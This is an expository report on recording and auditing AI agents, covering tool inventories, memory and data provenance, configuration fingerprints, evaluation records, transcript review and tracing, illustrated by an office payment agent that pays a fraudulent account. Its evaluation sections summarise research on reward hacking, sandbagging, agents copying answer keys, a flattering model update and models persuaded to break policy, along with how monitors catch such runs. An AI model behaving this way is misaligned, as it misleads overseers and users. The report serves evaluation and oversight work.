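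Bharti tracked the registry for 89 days using hashes and found that 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, and 3.3% changed their description. Three quarters of the servers that Bharti observed often enough never changed, while the most active 5% accounted for 61% of the changes. Comparing hashes each time the agent loads its tools therefore makes more sense than checking every tool at the same interval, and it takes very little work. Checks at a fixed interval would waste effort on stable servers and still miss changes in busy ones.

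The registry cannot replace the office's own copies, because its entries contain no tool definitions. Bharti measured descriptions of whole servers, each up to 100 characters long, not the descriptions an agent receives with each tool.

### What an unchanged hash leaves open

A tool's behavior can change while its definition stays the same. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested two releases of DBHub, a database server, with the same call in read-only mode. The older release changed the database, and the newer one rejected the call. Nothing relevant in the definition differed, so a hash of the definition would not have distinguished the two releases.

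Default settings cause similar problems. Kim and Kang also found that when a call left out the privacy setting, one release of GitHub's MCP server created a public code repository and the next created a private one. In this case the tool's definition had changed too, but if the scaffold has loaded the newer definition and the server still runs the older release, the call creates a public repository instead of the private one the definition describes. A reviewer would need to know both which definition the model read and which release carried out the call.

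Recording a tool's release number is not always enough, because the tool's responses can change while the number stays the same. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, sent the same test inputs to 59 tools on 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to give answers that differed from the recorded ones, although their versions were fixed. The office could copy this method by storing a few harmless queries with their expected answers and repeating them regularly. This would work well for looking up a supplier but less well for transfers, because a realistic test moves money. It would also miss side effects that don't appear in the answer, such as a tool sending a copy of each query to another company.

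### The inventory and the details of one use

Ezell and colleagues separate basic information about a tool, which belongs in any incident report, from details of the agent's interaction with it, which developers should keep and supply if investigators ask. The first kind makes a sensible standing inventory that changes only when the tool or the access to it changes. The second kind describes one use. For the transfer tool, the two might look like this:

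| Field | Standing inventory | The wrong payment |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and version | Bank's payment server, its release, hash of the definition | Release and definition in use at that minute |
| Actions | Make a transfer | Transfer of 4,800 euros to the account in the email |
| Services reached | The office's main bank account | Bank's reference number for the transfer |
| Access | Requires a bank login | Finance manager's login, which the office had stored in the scaffold |
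| Instructions | Description and user guide, as archived copies | The description in the model's prompt |
| State | Normally none | Balance and recent payments before and after |
| Errors | Known limits, such as rejected account formats | None |

The access row is easy to fill in badly. The inventory lists what anyone needs to use the tool, while the details of one use show how this agent got access. A user or the agent's developer can give it a login, or the agent can create an account itself. A reviewer who reads only "requires a bank login" would not learn that the payment agent acted with the finance manager's rights.

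State means the condition of the tool before, during and after the interaction. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a shopping cart's contents. Logs may not capture state. For example, screenshots of a browser may not show whether the user agreed to a data policy in an earlier session. The Model Context Protocol removed sessions in July 2026, so a server can no longer rely on a connection to link one call to the next (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Servers that need to keep state can return an identifier, such as a cart number, which the model includes in later calls. The identifier helps a reviewer find calls that belong together, but the server holds the cart's contents.

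Errors also come in two forms under MCP. A call to an unknown tool produces a protocol error, while a transfer that the bank rejects produces an ordinary result marked as a failure. Searching the log only for protocol errors would miss the rejected transfer.

### Data records

Datasheets cover the data used to develop a model, but an agent also reads data while it works, and these sources need their own record. The standing part of that record lists each source with its owner, its provenance (where the data comes from and who has altered it), its sensitivity and the uses the office permits. EventCatalog, a documentation product, has separate entries for an agent's tools and for the data stores it reads from or writes to.

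For the supplier database, the record could state that the finance department enters bank details from signed contracts, that some details belong to sole traders and are therefore personal data, and that agents may use the details to pay invoices but not for marketing. The invoice mailbox needs a different entry because anyone can send messages to it. The payment agent may receive an account number from either source, and the number itself doesn't show which one it came from.

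For that reason, provenance has to be attached to each item of data as well as to its source. PROV, a 2013 World Wide Web Consortium standard, links each item to the activity that produced it and to the person or program responsible. A small office could simply attach a label such as "from email, not confirmed" to the account number. If software keeps the label attached as the agents pass the number on, the scaffold can hold the payment, and a reviewer can later check whether it should have been held.

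The record of a retrieval shows the query, the time, the entries returned and the version of the source. The office should store either the retrieved text or a reference to a database that preserves earlier values, because a simple link to the supplier database would lead to the current entry, which may have changed by the time anyone investigates. Storing the text creates another copy of sensitive data, so the reference is better where the database's history is reliable.

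Ezell and colleagues also want the record to cover what data a tool collects about its user and whether it passes that data to third parties. The weather tool that reports queries to an analytics service shows why a tool's own description may not be enough to fill in this field.

### Memory records

An agent with long-term memory creates some of its own data, and a mistake in that data can cause harm weeks later. For example, the invoice agent might read the fraudulent email and store a note that the supplier has a new bank account. The next month, the supplier sends a genuine invoice with no bank details on it. The agent retrieves the note and the office pays the fraudster again, but the log of this second payment contains no suspicious email.

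The office first needs a rule on what agents may store. The rule might allow notes on the layout of a supplier's invoices but forbid bank details, which belong in the supplier database. Without it, a reviewer who found bank details in an agent's notes could not tell whether the agent had misbehaved or done what the office intended.

Each memory entry needs the name of the agent or person that wrote it, the time, the run, and the source of the information. A model can easily drop the source when it summarises. "An email claims that the supplier has changed its bank" can become "the supplier has changed its bank", which gives a later agent no reason to check. A link to the original email lets a reviewer compare it with the entry.

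The record should also show every time an agent retrieved the entry, because an entry that no agent has read cannot have influenced a payment. A retrieved entry may still have made no difference, so the reviewer would have to look at what the agent did next. When someone corrects an entry, the system should keep the earlier value with the time and reason for the change. Deletion is harder because privacy rules may require the content to disappear. The system can then keep the entry's identifier, the time, the reason and the person responsible, so that a reviewer can at least see that the entry existed.

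Which memory the agent read also matters. Kim and Kang had a model ask for a task list in an empty session of the agent system OpenClaw. After a reconnection to a different session, the same request returned a task from that session. The request and the tool definition were unchanged, so only a session identifier would have explained the result.

### AI bills of materials

A bill of materials is a list of a product's parts. Software companies use one, for example, to find which of their products contain a library with a newly discovered flaw. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP. CycloneDX added support for machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX added profiles for AI systems and datasets in 2024.

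An AI bill of materials for the payment agent could list the model and its supplier, the licence, known training data, the scaffold's software libraries and hashes of the files. A CycloneDX bill can also list outside services, their addresses and the kinds of data they exchange. Software can produce much of the bill automatically and search thousands of bills at once. If a library turned out to leak passwords, the office would quickly know whether the agent's scaffold was affected.

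But a bill of materials usually describes a product at release, while an agent loads tool definitions from servers, retrieves data and reads its memory as it runs. All of these can change without a new release. The bill can correctly list the bank's payment server and still not show which tools the server offered to the finance manager's login on the day of the payment. Nor would it normally show the limit of 5,000 euros or whether anyone had approved the access. Both formats allow custom entries, so the office could add such facts, but standard software would not be able to check them. The bill works best as the parts list in a larger record, with links to the stored tool definitions and permissions.

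### Granted and used permissions

Ezell and colleagues include excessive tool access among the factors that can cause incidents, because an attacker who takes control of an agent can use everything the agent can reach. A common way to check for excessive access is to compare the permissions an agent has with those it uses.

Suppose the office gave the payment agent permission to use six tools: checking the balance, making a transfer, looking up a supplier's bank details, creating a standing order, cancelling a transfer and downloading a statement. In 200 tests, the agent used only the first two, so four of its six permissions (67%) went unused.

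This is a good reason to ask why the agent has the other four, but it doesn't prove that they are excessive, partly because 200 tests are too few to measure the use of rarely needed tools well. If a tool goes unused in 200 runs, and the tests are a fair sample of real work, the true rate of use could still be as high as about 1.5% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or four or five uses a month in an office that makes 300 payments a month. The tests were also not a fair sample, because every one involved a known supplier at its usual account, so the agent had little occasion to look up bank details.

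An unused tool may point to a fault in the agent. The lookup tool could have exposed the changed account, but perhaps its description was so vague that the model never chose it. In that case, the office should rewrite the description and test again with changed accounts. The tool for cancelling a transfer is meant for emergencies, so the office might keep it but require a person's approval.

The standing-order tool is harder to justify, because the agent's stated purpose is to pay individual invoices and a fraudulent standing order would lose money every month. Removing the tool is unlikely to disrupt normal payments. Liu and colleagues had language models rewrite MCP servers to simulate updates, and found that removing redundant tools had a negligible effect on agents' existing tasks, whereas adding or modifying tools severely impaired their performance. An office still has to judge which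 tools are redundant, so the inventory should note who granted each permission, for what purpose, and when the agent last used it.

Counting tools can also hide excess capability within a tool the agent uses all the time. The transfer tool counts as used, even though the agent never used it to pay a new account in the tests. To find that gap, the office would have to compare the arguments the schema allows with those in the agent's calls.

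## Recording changes and evaluation results

All 200 tests of the payment agent used configuration 12. If the office then rewrites the system prompt or adds a tool, the agent is different, and the old results may no longer apply to it. A reader can use a score only if the record shows which configuration produced it and what has changed since.

Test scores also depend on the software that runs the test. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the language model LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on the knowledge test MMLU in one report and 48.8 in another because the evaluation software differed.

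A model can also change while its name stays the same. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later said that its pre-release tests had looked good, but that none had specifically measured this behaviour. Anyone who had evaluated GPT-4o in ChatGPT a week before the update had tested a model that behaved noticeably differently.

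Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents on nine benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* and found that some providers replace the model behind a network address without telling customers. Services that resell access to models may also supply a compressed version under the original name.

### A fingerprint for the configuration

A configuration fingerprint is a single hash computed from a list of everything that makes up the agent. The office would write this list, called a manifest, in a fixed format and hash it in the same way as a tool definition. The payment agent's manifest might contain:

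- **Model:** the provider, the exact version identifier and the address the scaffold calls
- **Settings:** temperature (which controls how random the model's output is), maximum output length and reasoning effort
- **Instructions:** a hash of the full system prompt
- **Scaffold:** the code version and the versions of its software libraries
- **Tools:** a hash of each definition and the release of each server
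- **Permissions:** the name of the login, its rights and the limit of 5,000 euros
- **Memory:** the rules on what the agent may store

The manifest should leave out passwords. It should also leave out the contents of the supplier database and the agent's memory, which change so often that almost every run would get a new hash. The office can instead record the state of the database and memory with each run. As with tool definitions, it should keep the manifest itself along with the hash.

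The fingerprint covers only what the office can see. If the provider replaces the model under an unchanged identifier, the fingerprint stays the same. Batzner and colleagues chose to give every evaluation run its own random identifier rather than identify evaluations by a fixed set of parameters. Their format also stores whatever context is available, so that repeated or conflicting results stay visible. The office can use both methods, grouping runs that should behave alike by fingerprint and using the run identifiers to keep them separate when their behavior differs.

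### Change logs and decision records

A change log has one entry for each change to the agent. Each entry gives the date, the person who made the change, the old and new values, the fingerprints before and after, the reason, the approver, and the tests that followed. It should also explain how to undo the change, because someone may need to do so quickly.

The Grok incident of May 2025 is a good argument for having software write the log. According to xAI, the change to the system prompt was unauthorised and bypassed the company's review process. A log that people fill in by hand will probably omit this sort of change. If the scaffold computes the fingerprint whenever it starts, an unapproved prompt produces a fingerprint that matches no approved entry, and the scaffold can shut down. After the incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, which lets outsiders do some of this checking.

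The log should also record changes to the tests. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends that evaluators who adjust a test as they go document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. For example, the best score from fifteen prompts measures something different from the score on a single prompt.

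A design decision record explains a choice that the change log only dates. Software developers often keep such notes, which set out the question, the options, the decision, its expected consequences and the conditions for revisiting it. For the payment agent, one record might concern the approval limit:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Above what amount must a person approve a transfer? |
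| Options | 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 euros |
| Decision | 5,000 euros, by the finance manager |
| Reason | Leaves about 45 of 300 monthly payments to approve |
| Assumptions | Invoices carry the supplier's correct account number |
| Revisit if | The office pays a wrong account, or approvals take too long |

The assumptions row is the most useful here. The finance manager chose the limit to guard against large mistakes, but a limit on the amount does little to stop payment of an invoice with the wrong account number. If she had written down her assumption, somebody might have asked whether the office had tested it.

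### Which changes call for new tests

Repeating every test after every change is the safest rule, and for a small office it may be affordable. Kapoor and colleagues paid an average of $13 per evaluation on their cheapest benchmark and more than $450 on their most expensive. Where the cost is too high, the type of change can determine what to repeat:

| Change | Tests |
|---|---|
| Model version or provider | The whole set |
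| System prompt, even one sentence | The whole set |
| Scaffold code that alters what the model reads | The whole set |
| New tool, or a tool that accepts new input | Old tests that use the tool, plus new ones for the new input |
| Permission or spending limit | Cases just below and just above the new limit |
| New kind of task or supplier | New tests, before the agent starts on it |
| No known change | A small fixed set, repeated on a schedule |

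The last row is there because some providers replace models without notice. If the agent suddenly gets several invoices wrong that it has handled correctly every week for months, the office should suspect a change it can't see.

Repeating old tests finds only the failures that somebody has already thought of, as OpenAI discovered with GPT-4o. The person who approves a change should therefore also ask what it could make worse that the tests don't cover. Tests can also come from incidents. After the wrong payment, the office should permanently add invoices with changed bank accounts to its test set.

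### What an evaluation record contains

An evaluation record has to make sense to someone who wasn't there. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to state the purpose of the test and the setting it is meant to represent, and to disclose their relationship with the developer. The rest of the record describes what they ran and how they counted. For the payment agent, it might look like this:

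| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and evaluator | Decide whether the agent may pay invoices unattended; tested by the office itself |
| Task set and version | 200 invoices from 2025, version 3, with a hash of the file |
| Scaffold | As in configuration 12, with its fingerprint |
| Tools | All six, connected to a test copy of the bank's server |
| Budget | At most 20 steps and five minutes per invoice |
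| Attempts | One per invoice |
| Scoring rule | The right amount reaches the right account exactly once, with approval where required |
| Human help | A clerk approved transfers above 5,000 euros; no other help |
| Exclusions | Three unreadable scans, removed before testing |
| Transcripts | All 200, with their location and who may read them |
| Result and uncertainty | 188 of 200 correct (94%); 95% interval 89.8% to 96.5% |

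Each field can change the meaning of the score. Batzner and colleagues reran public benchmarks and found that, for one of them, the same recipe produced a different selection of examples because newer data-processing software had put the rows in a different order. A hash of the actual tasks would have revealed this, but a version number for the task set would not.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) collects similar examples for other fields. On one cybersecurity test, researchers raised performance by 10% just by installing missing software packages. On another, agents kept improving as their budget grew to 50 million tokens, so a result from a small budget is weak evidence of what an attacker with more money could do. A bug in a scoring rule led evaluators to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on HCAST, a set of software tasks.

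The number of attempts needs particular care because the same results can be scored in different ways. Suppose the office ran each invoice five times and the agent handled one invoice correctly in four of those runs. That invoice counts as 80% in an average, as a success if one correct attempt is enough, and as a failure if the agent must be right every time. The strictest measure, often written pass^k, estimates the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. For a task with c successes in n attempts, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The evaluator then averages the estimates over all tasks. Consistency matters a great deal for payments, but the office actually made only one attempt per invoice, which isn't enough to measure it.

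Human help is easy to forget because it feels like part of running the test. If a clerk restarted the agent when it got stuck or told it which of two invoices to pay, the result measures the combined performance of the agent and the clerk.

### How much 94% can tell the office

A confidence interval gives a range of success rates that fit the observed result. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends one for almost every evaluation, because readers want to know how a system would do on similar tasks, not only on the ones in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks may rest on unstated assumptions or fail to quantify uncertainty accurately.

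For a simple count of successes, the Wilson interval is a good choice. With n tests, an observed success rate p and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

[ p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / [ 1 + z²/n ]

For the payment agent, n is 200 and p is 188/200, or 0.94. The middle of the interval is (0.94 + 0.0096) / 1.0192, which is about 0.932, and the distance to either limit is about 0.034. The interval runs from about 89.8% to 96.5%. It is not centred on 94% because the formula pulls extreme results slightly towards 50%. This also avoids the zero-width interval that the simplest textbook formula gives when an agent passes every test.

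The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the work the agent will do. If the 200 invoices came from only ten suppliers with ten layouts, the real uncertainty would be larger. A wider interval would still not fix the more serious problem in the office's test set, which appears once the results are split by type of invoice:

| Type of invoice | Tests | Correct | 95% interval |
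|---|---|---|---|
| Usual account, up to 5,000 euros | 170 | 161 | 90.2% to 97.2% |
| Usual account, above 5,000 euros | 30 | 27 | 74.4% to 96.5% |
| Known supplier, changed account | 0 | – | No evidence |
| New supplier | 0 | – | No evidence |

Someone has to add the two empty rows by hand, because software that summarises results lists only the types of invoice it finds. Even if the agent failed on every invoice with a changed account, its overall success rate would barely change. If such invoices made up 1% of the office's work and the agent handled 94% of the others correctly, the overall rate would be 93.1%, well inside the interval. The office would need to test these invoices separately. If the agent handled 50 of them without a failure, the lower limit for that type would be about 93%.

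The 12 failures aren't equally serious either. In 11 of them, the agent left a valid invoice unpaid, which leads to a reminder and perhaps a late fee. In the other, it paid the same invoice twice. A single success rate doesn't show this difference, so the record should include a separate count for each type of failure.

Intervals also help the office compare configurations, although checking whether they overlap is a crude test if both configurations were tested on the same invoices. Suppose configuration 13 handles 192 of the 200 correctly, fixing nine of the old failures and introducing five new ones. A nine-to-five split could easily arise by chance (p = 0.42), so the office has no good evidence that the new configuration is better. It should still read the transcripts of the five new failures before switching.

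### Why scores need transcripts

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a score without transcripts can misstate what an agent can do, fail to predict how useful the agent will be in real work, or hide harmful actions it took to reach a correct result.

They tested their argument on τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline customers under a written policy. They examined runs by 13 models, starting with tasks that almost every agent failed and that stronger agents failed relatively more often. They used these to develop a rubric, had two language models apply it to the transcripts, and checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had an expected answer that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or grading. Without the faulty tasks, the average pass^5 score rose from 20.8%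 to 40.0%.

These averages imply that agents scored only about 1.6% on the 25 faulty tasks, so removing them necessarily almost doubled the result. Nearly impossible tasks would produce such a low score, but some of the 25 may just have been hard, since the search began with low success rates. A team at Amazon that had checked the same benchmark by hand agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks. The exact list is debatable, but both teams rejected about half of the benchmark.

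The transcripts also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same on the benchmark, but customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the policy about four times as often. This difference matters to anyone choosing an agent that will read emails from strangers.

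Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times, with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They then used language models to search 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks for specific behaviour. On one benchmark, agents found the answer key or a copy of the answers online in eight cases. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, so some of these failures may be due more to the test environment than to the agent.

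A scaffold from the official τ-Bench repository included actual test tasks among the examples it showed the model. Kapoor and colleagues noticed this in the logs after they had paid for the runs, and they discarded the results. From the scores alone, the agent would have seemed to perform well.

They checked a sample of the transcripts that the language models had flagged. This measures false alarms but not missed cases, so there may be more than eight copied answers. They also found that agents that verified their work were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This is a correlation, and work on easier tasks may also be easier to verify.

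Researchers need labelled transcripts to measure how much automated monitors miss. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, built the MALT dataset for this purpose. It contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. The labelled behaviour includes reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting the test or ignoring its rules, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately performs below its ability.

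METR found 103 natural examples of reward hacking by looking for unusual scores, searching for keywords such as "cheating" and reviewing the results by hand. Natural sandbagging was harder to find, so METR mostly instructed a model to sandbag, which produced most of the 1,505 prompted runs. A second model then edited the reasoning traces to remove mentions of the instruction. People reviewed 1,014 harmless runs, while another 8,229 are only presumed harmless, with an estimated labelling error of 6%.

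On the reviewed transcripts, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs while wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless ones. Access to reasoning traces was important for detecting sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking, which usually leaves evidence in the code an agent writes. METR warns that its prompted examples are often obvious and that some sandbagging probably can't be detected from transcripts.

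Even a false-alarm rate of 5% matters when bad runs are rare. If 1% of 10,000 runs were bad, such a monitor would catch 80 to 90 of them and raise 495 false alarms, so only about one in seven flagged runs would be bad. People would still have to read the flagged runs, but monitors make this reading manageable, which is presumably why government evaluators have adopted them. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, built one to search its past evaluations for cheating. Its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* encourages others to share their methods.

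*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends deciding the purpose of the analysis first. The purchasing office would want to know whether the agent got its correct results in a way that would also work on other invoices. A person could find out by reading the 200 short transcripts, which would take a day or two. The successes would reveal more than the 12 failures. In all 188 successes, the agent paid the account number it had received without looking up the supplier's bank details, and its results were correct only because every account number in the test happened to be correct.

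### Objections to log analysis

Many of the problems found in transcripts are faults in benchmarks, and better design can prevent some of them. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that its checklist reduced overestimation on CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, by 33%. Kirgis and colleagues accept the case for fixing benchmarks in theory, but argue that even careful designers can't foresee every shortcut, particularly as tasks get longer. Transcripts are also one of the main ways to discover what needs fixing.

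Kirgis and colleagues argue that an evaluation is supposed to predict later behaviour, and that an unexpected shortcut may stop working when the scaffold or the environment changes. This is their answer to the view that only outcomes matter, however the agent achieved them. For example, the payment agent trusted the number it received, which worked in every test but failed with the first fraudulent email.

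The more practical objection is that log analysis has the same weaknesses as the evaluations it is meant to check. Language models judge the transcripts, someone has to check their judgments, and reading very long transcripts several times is expensive. The reply is that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, and that reading a few transcripts closely is more useful than doing additional runs.

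This seems plausible, but Kirgis and colleagues give no cost comparison, and their results show that people would still have a lot of work to do. On τ-Bench, GPT-5 found 92% of the tasks they had judged faulty, but about a third of the tasks it flagged were sound. A model like this can help narrow down what a person has to read, but letting it decide on its own which tasks to exclude would be risky, especially since every exclusion changes the score.

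Developers may also object that published transcripts reveal trade secrets or personal data, or let future models train on the test. Kirgis and colleagues suggest redacting transcripts and giving independent evaluators controlled access.

### Reporting standards and their uptake

Several groups have tried to standardise what evaluators report. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), lists 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemicals or biological agents. The criteria include the exact model version, the grading method, the number of runs, human performance on the same test, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. STREAM assesses how well a developer reports a test, so a full report of a poor test can still score well.

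Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were partly met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. None of the reports gave an example question or full details of how the developer tried to get the best performance from the model.

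One of their cases shows how an omitted detail can mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, so a reader would have concluded that the newer model was no better. OpenAI had used a version of the test with a single correct answer per question. On the harder version that the test's developer recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

All three reports predate STREAM, so they provide a baseline but don't measure its uptake. The three researchers had helped write the standard, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. No developer appears to have said publicly that it follows STREAM.

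*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which deals with the quality of the test itself, covering how designers set up tasks and decide what counts as success. Its examples include a version of τ-Bench that counted empty responses as successes. Such flaws can distort scores by up to 100% in relative terms. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves agents mostly outside its own guidance and refers evaluators to this checklist, among other documents. The referral is a sign of official recognition but doesn't show how many benchmark designers use the checklist.

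It also refers them to NIST's AI 800-2, which covers language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented it in January 2026 as a draft of voluntary practices and invited comments until the end of March. NIST does not seem to have published a final version.

Shared formats have spread fastest, partly because they need less cooperation from developers. The format of Batzner and colleagues records who ran a test, which model and settings they used, and how they calculated the score. It can also store an agent's tool calls. By May 2026 their public database held more than 200,000 results, but software had converted many of these from existing leaderboards, papers and logs, and any details those sources left out are missing. Averaged across the 31 source formats, only 23% of entries give the temperature setting and 27% the platform that ran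 the model. Batzner and colleagues' format still only partly supports tests of several agents working together.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) use this database in *Evaluation Cards* to show readers what is missing from a published result. They examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Where a developer and an outside party had both published results for the same model and benchmark, the outside party reported 16.6% of these settings on average and the developer reported none. These figures cover only what is in the database, and some of the missing details may exist in appendices that the conversion software did not read.

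| Standard | What it covers | Use for agents | Known uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Reports on chemical and biological tests | Limited; many criteria carry over | No developer known to have adopted it |
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Design of tasks and scoring | Made for agents | Recommended by an international network |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Planning, running and reporting automated tests | Included | Draft |
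| *Every Eval Ever* | File format for results | Tool calls included; several agents only in part | More than 200,000 results, many converted |
| *Evaluation Cards* | Display of results and missing details | Extra fields for agents | Applied by its creators to about 102,000 results |

Reporting was worst for agents in this last survey. Reuel and colleagues looked for three extra fields in agent results and found that two, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, were missing in every case. A customer comparing two agents by their published scores will therefore usually have to ask both developers how many steps, tokens or minutes each agent was allowed.

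## Recording what an agent does during a run

Evaluation transcripts cover only test runs, so someone reviewing the mistaken payment needs a transcript of the run in which the agent made it. They also need records of the scaffold's checks, any approval and the bank's response.

### One tool call in the log

Suppose the wrong payment took place on 14 September 2026, in a run of about nine seconds with a single tool call. A compact log entry might look like this:

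| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Run 8841, payment agent, configuration 12, task received from the coordinator |
| Context | 10:32:07. System prompt, six tool definitions and the task: pay invoice 2291, 4,800 euros, to the supplier's account ending in 4471 |
| Model output | 10:32:10. Reasoning: "The amount is below the limit and I have the account number." Request: make_transfer |
| Scaffold's check | Amount no higher than 5,000 euros: passed. No other rule ran |
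| Approval | Not required |
| Call | 10:32:11. make_transfer, 4,800 euros, account ending in 4471, finance manager's login |
| Result | 10:32:12. Accepted, with the bank's reference number |
| Next step | 10:32:15. The model reads the result and writes its final message: "Invoice 2291 has been paid." |

The log should preserve the prompt as the scaffold sent it to the model. To save space, a scaffold may shorten old messages or drop part of a long tool result. If the log holds only the original messages, a reviewer can't tell which parts of them reached the model.

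Saving every prompt in full takes a lot of space, because each one repeats most of the one before. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the prompts of a 50-step run total 2.55 million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. A log can instead store what each step added and what the scaffold removed, as long as software can rebuild any prompt exactly.

The model's request and the call the scaffold sends need separate entries because they can differ. For example, the model might write 4,800 euros as "4.800", as many Europeans would, and the scaffold might read this as four euros and eighty cents. A reviewer who saw only the final call would blame the model for the scaffold's mistake.

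The entry for the check names the rule that ran, because "passed" alone might suggest that the scaffold had also checked the account. Similarly, "not required" is clearer than an empty approval field, which could also mean that the approval was missing from the log. For a transfer of 6,000 euros, the entry would give the finance manager's name, the time of her decision and a copy of what she saw. If her screen showed only the supplier's name and the amount, she could not have noticed the new account.

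The scaffold should log each tool call before sending it and add the result afterwards. Suppose an agent pays invoices for an office by bank transfer. If the scaffold waits for the result before logging the call, and crashes after the bank has moved the money, the log will have no record of the transfer. The agent may then pay the invoice again when it restarts.

A reviewer can tell from this entry that the amount was within the limit, that the check ran and that nobody approved the payment. The agent had a tool for looking up the supplier's bank details but did not use it. Nothing in its context indicated that the account was new. The entry doesn't show where the account number came from, because that information is in the logs of the invoice agent and the coordinator.

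### Traces and spans

Software teams usually store such steps as spans. A span is a timed record of one operation, with a start, an end, an identifier and the identifier of the larger operation to which it belongs. All the spans of one run form a trace. (A reasoning trace is something else.) The trace of the wrong payment might look like this:

```
invoke_agent payment agent       0.0 – 8.9 s
    chat (first model call)      0.1 – 3.6 s
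    execute_tool make_transfer   4.0 – 5.1 s
    chat (second model call)     5.2 – 8.8 s
```

A reviewer can tell from the times alone that no person read and approved the transfer request, because the transfer began 0.4 seconds after the model generated it. There is also no span for a supplier lookup, so if the agent's final message mentioned one, the reviewer would have good reason to doubt that it happened.

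OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how programs record spans and similar data. Its conventions for generative AI specify names for the operations and fields, so that one tool can read the traces of agents from different developers. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls, tool calls and retrievals from data sources:

| Operation | Fields normally recorded, where available | Fields the developer has to switch on |
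|---|---|---|
| Model call | Provider, model requested, model that answered, settings such as temperature, token counts, reason for stopping, errors | System instructions, messages to and from the model, tool definitions |
| Tool call | Tool's name and description, identifier of the call, errors | Arguments, result |
| Retrieval | Identifier of the data source, errors | Query, documents returned |

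With the default settings, the trace of the wrong payment would therefore show that the agent called make_transfer, that the call took 1.1 seconds and that it produced no error. It would omit the account, the amount, the task from the coordinator and everything the model wrote. This is enough for an engineer investigating why an agent is slow, but a reviewer could not confirm from it which payment the agent had made.

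By default, OpenTelemetry's conventions record no content, because prompts and tool results are often large and may contain personal data, and the engineers who monitor a system's performance don't necessarily have the right to read its users' messages. A developer can instead put the content directly on the spans, which suits testing, or store it separately and put a reference on the span, which OpenTelemetry recommends for busy or sensitive systems in production. The purchasing office would do best to store content from live payments separately, because it could then restrict who reads the invoices. As of April 2026, however, the conventions had no common format for the references, so an outside reviewer would need the office's help to match content to spans.

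A system with tracing does not necessarily keep the content of the calls it records. Greptime (2026), a database company, shows that a single line of Python starts recording calls to OpenAI's models, but that developers have to explicitly turn on the capture of prompts and answers. The office should therefore make a test payment and check that the account number appears in the stored record.

The default fields record the model requested separately from the model that answered, so a reviewer can see when a request for "gpt-4" was answered by a dated version such as "gpt-4-0613". The span for a tool call normally includes the tool's description, so a malicious instruction in that description would probably be in the trace. If the model read a tool's description but did not call the tool, the description is missing from the trace unless the developer records all the definitions, so the office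 still needs the stored copies in its tool inventory.

The record of a tool call has no fields for an approver or the scaffold's own checks. The office can add these fields, but other companies' software will not be able to interpret them.

Many monitoring systems also save only a sample of their traces to limit costs. If the office kept one trace in ten, there would be a 90% chance that it had no trace of the wrong payment. Sampling works for measuring speed, since a tenth of the runs gives a good average, but an agent that moves money needs a trace of every run. If a developer stores content separately, OpenTelemetry recommends saving it even for runs that sampling leaves out. A reviewer who finds no trace of a run should therefore also search the content store.

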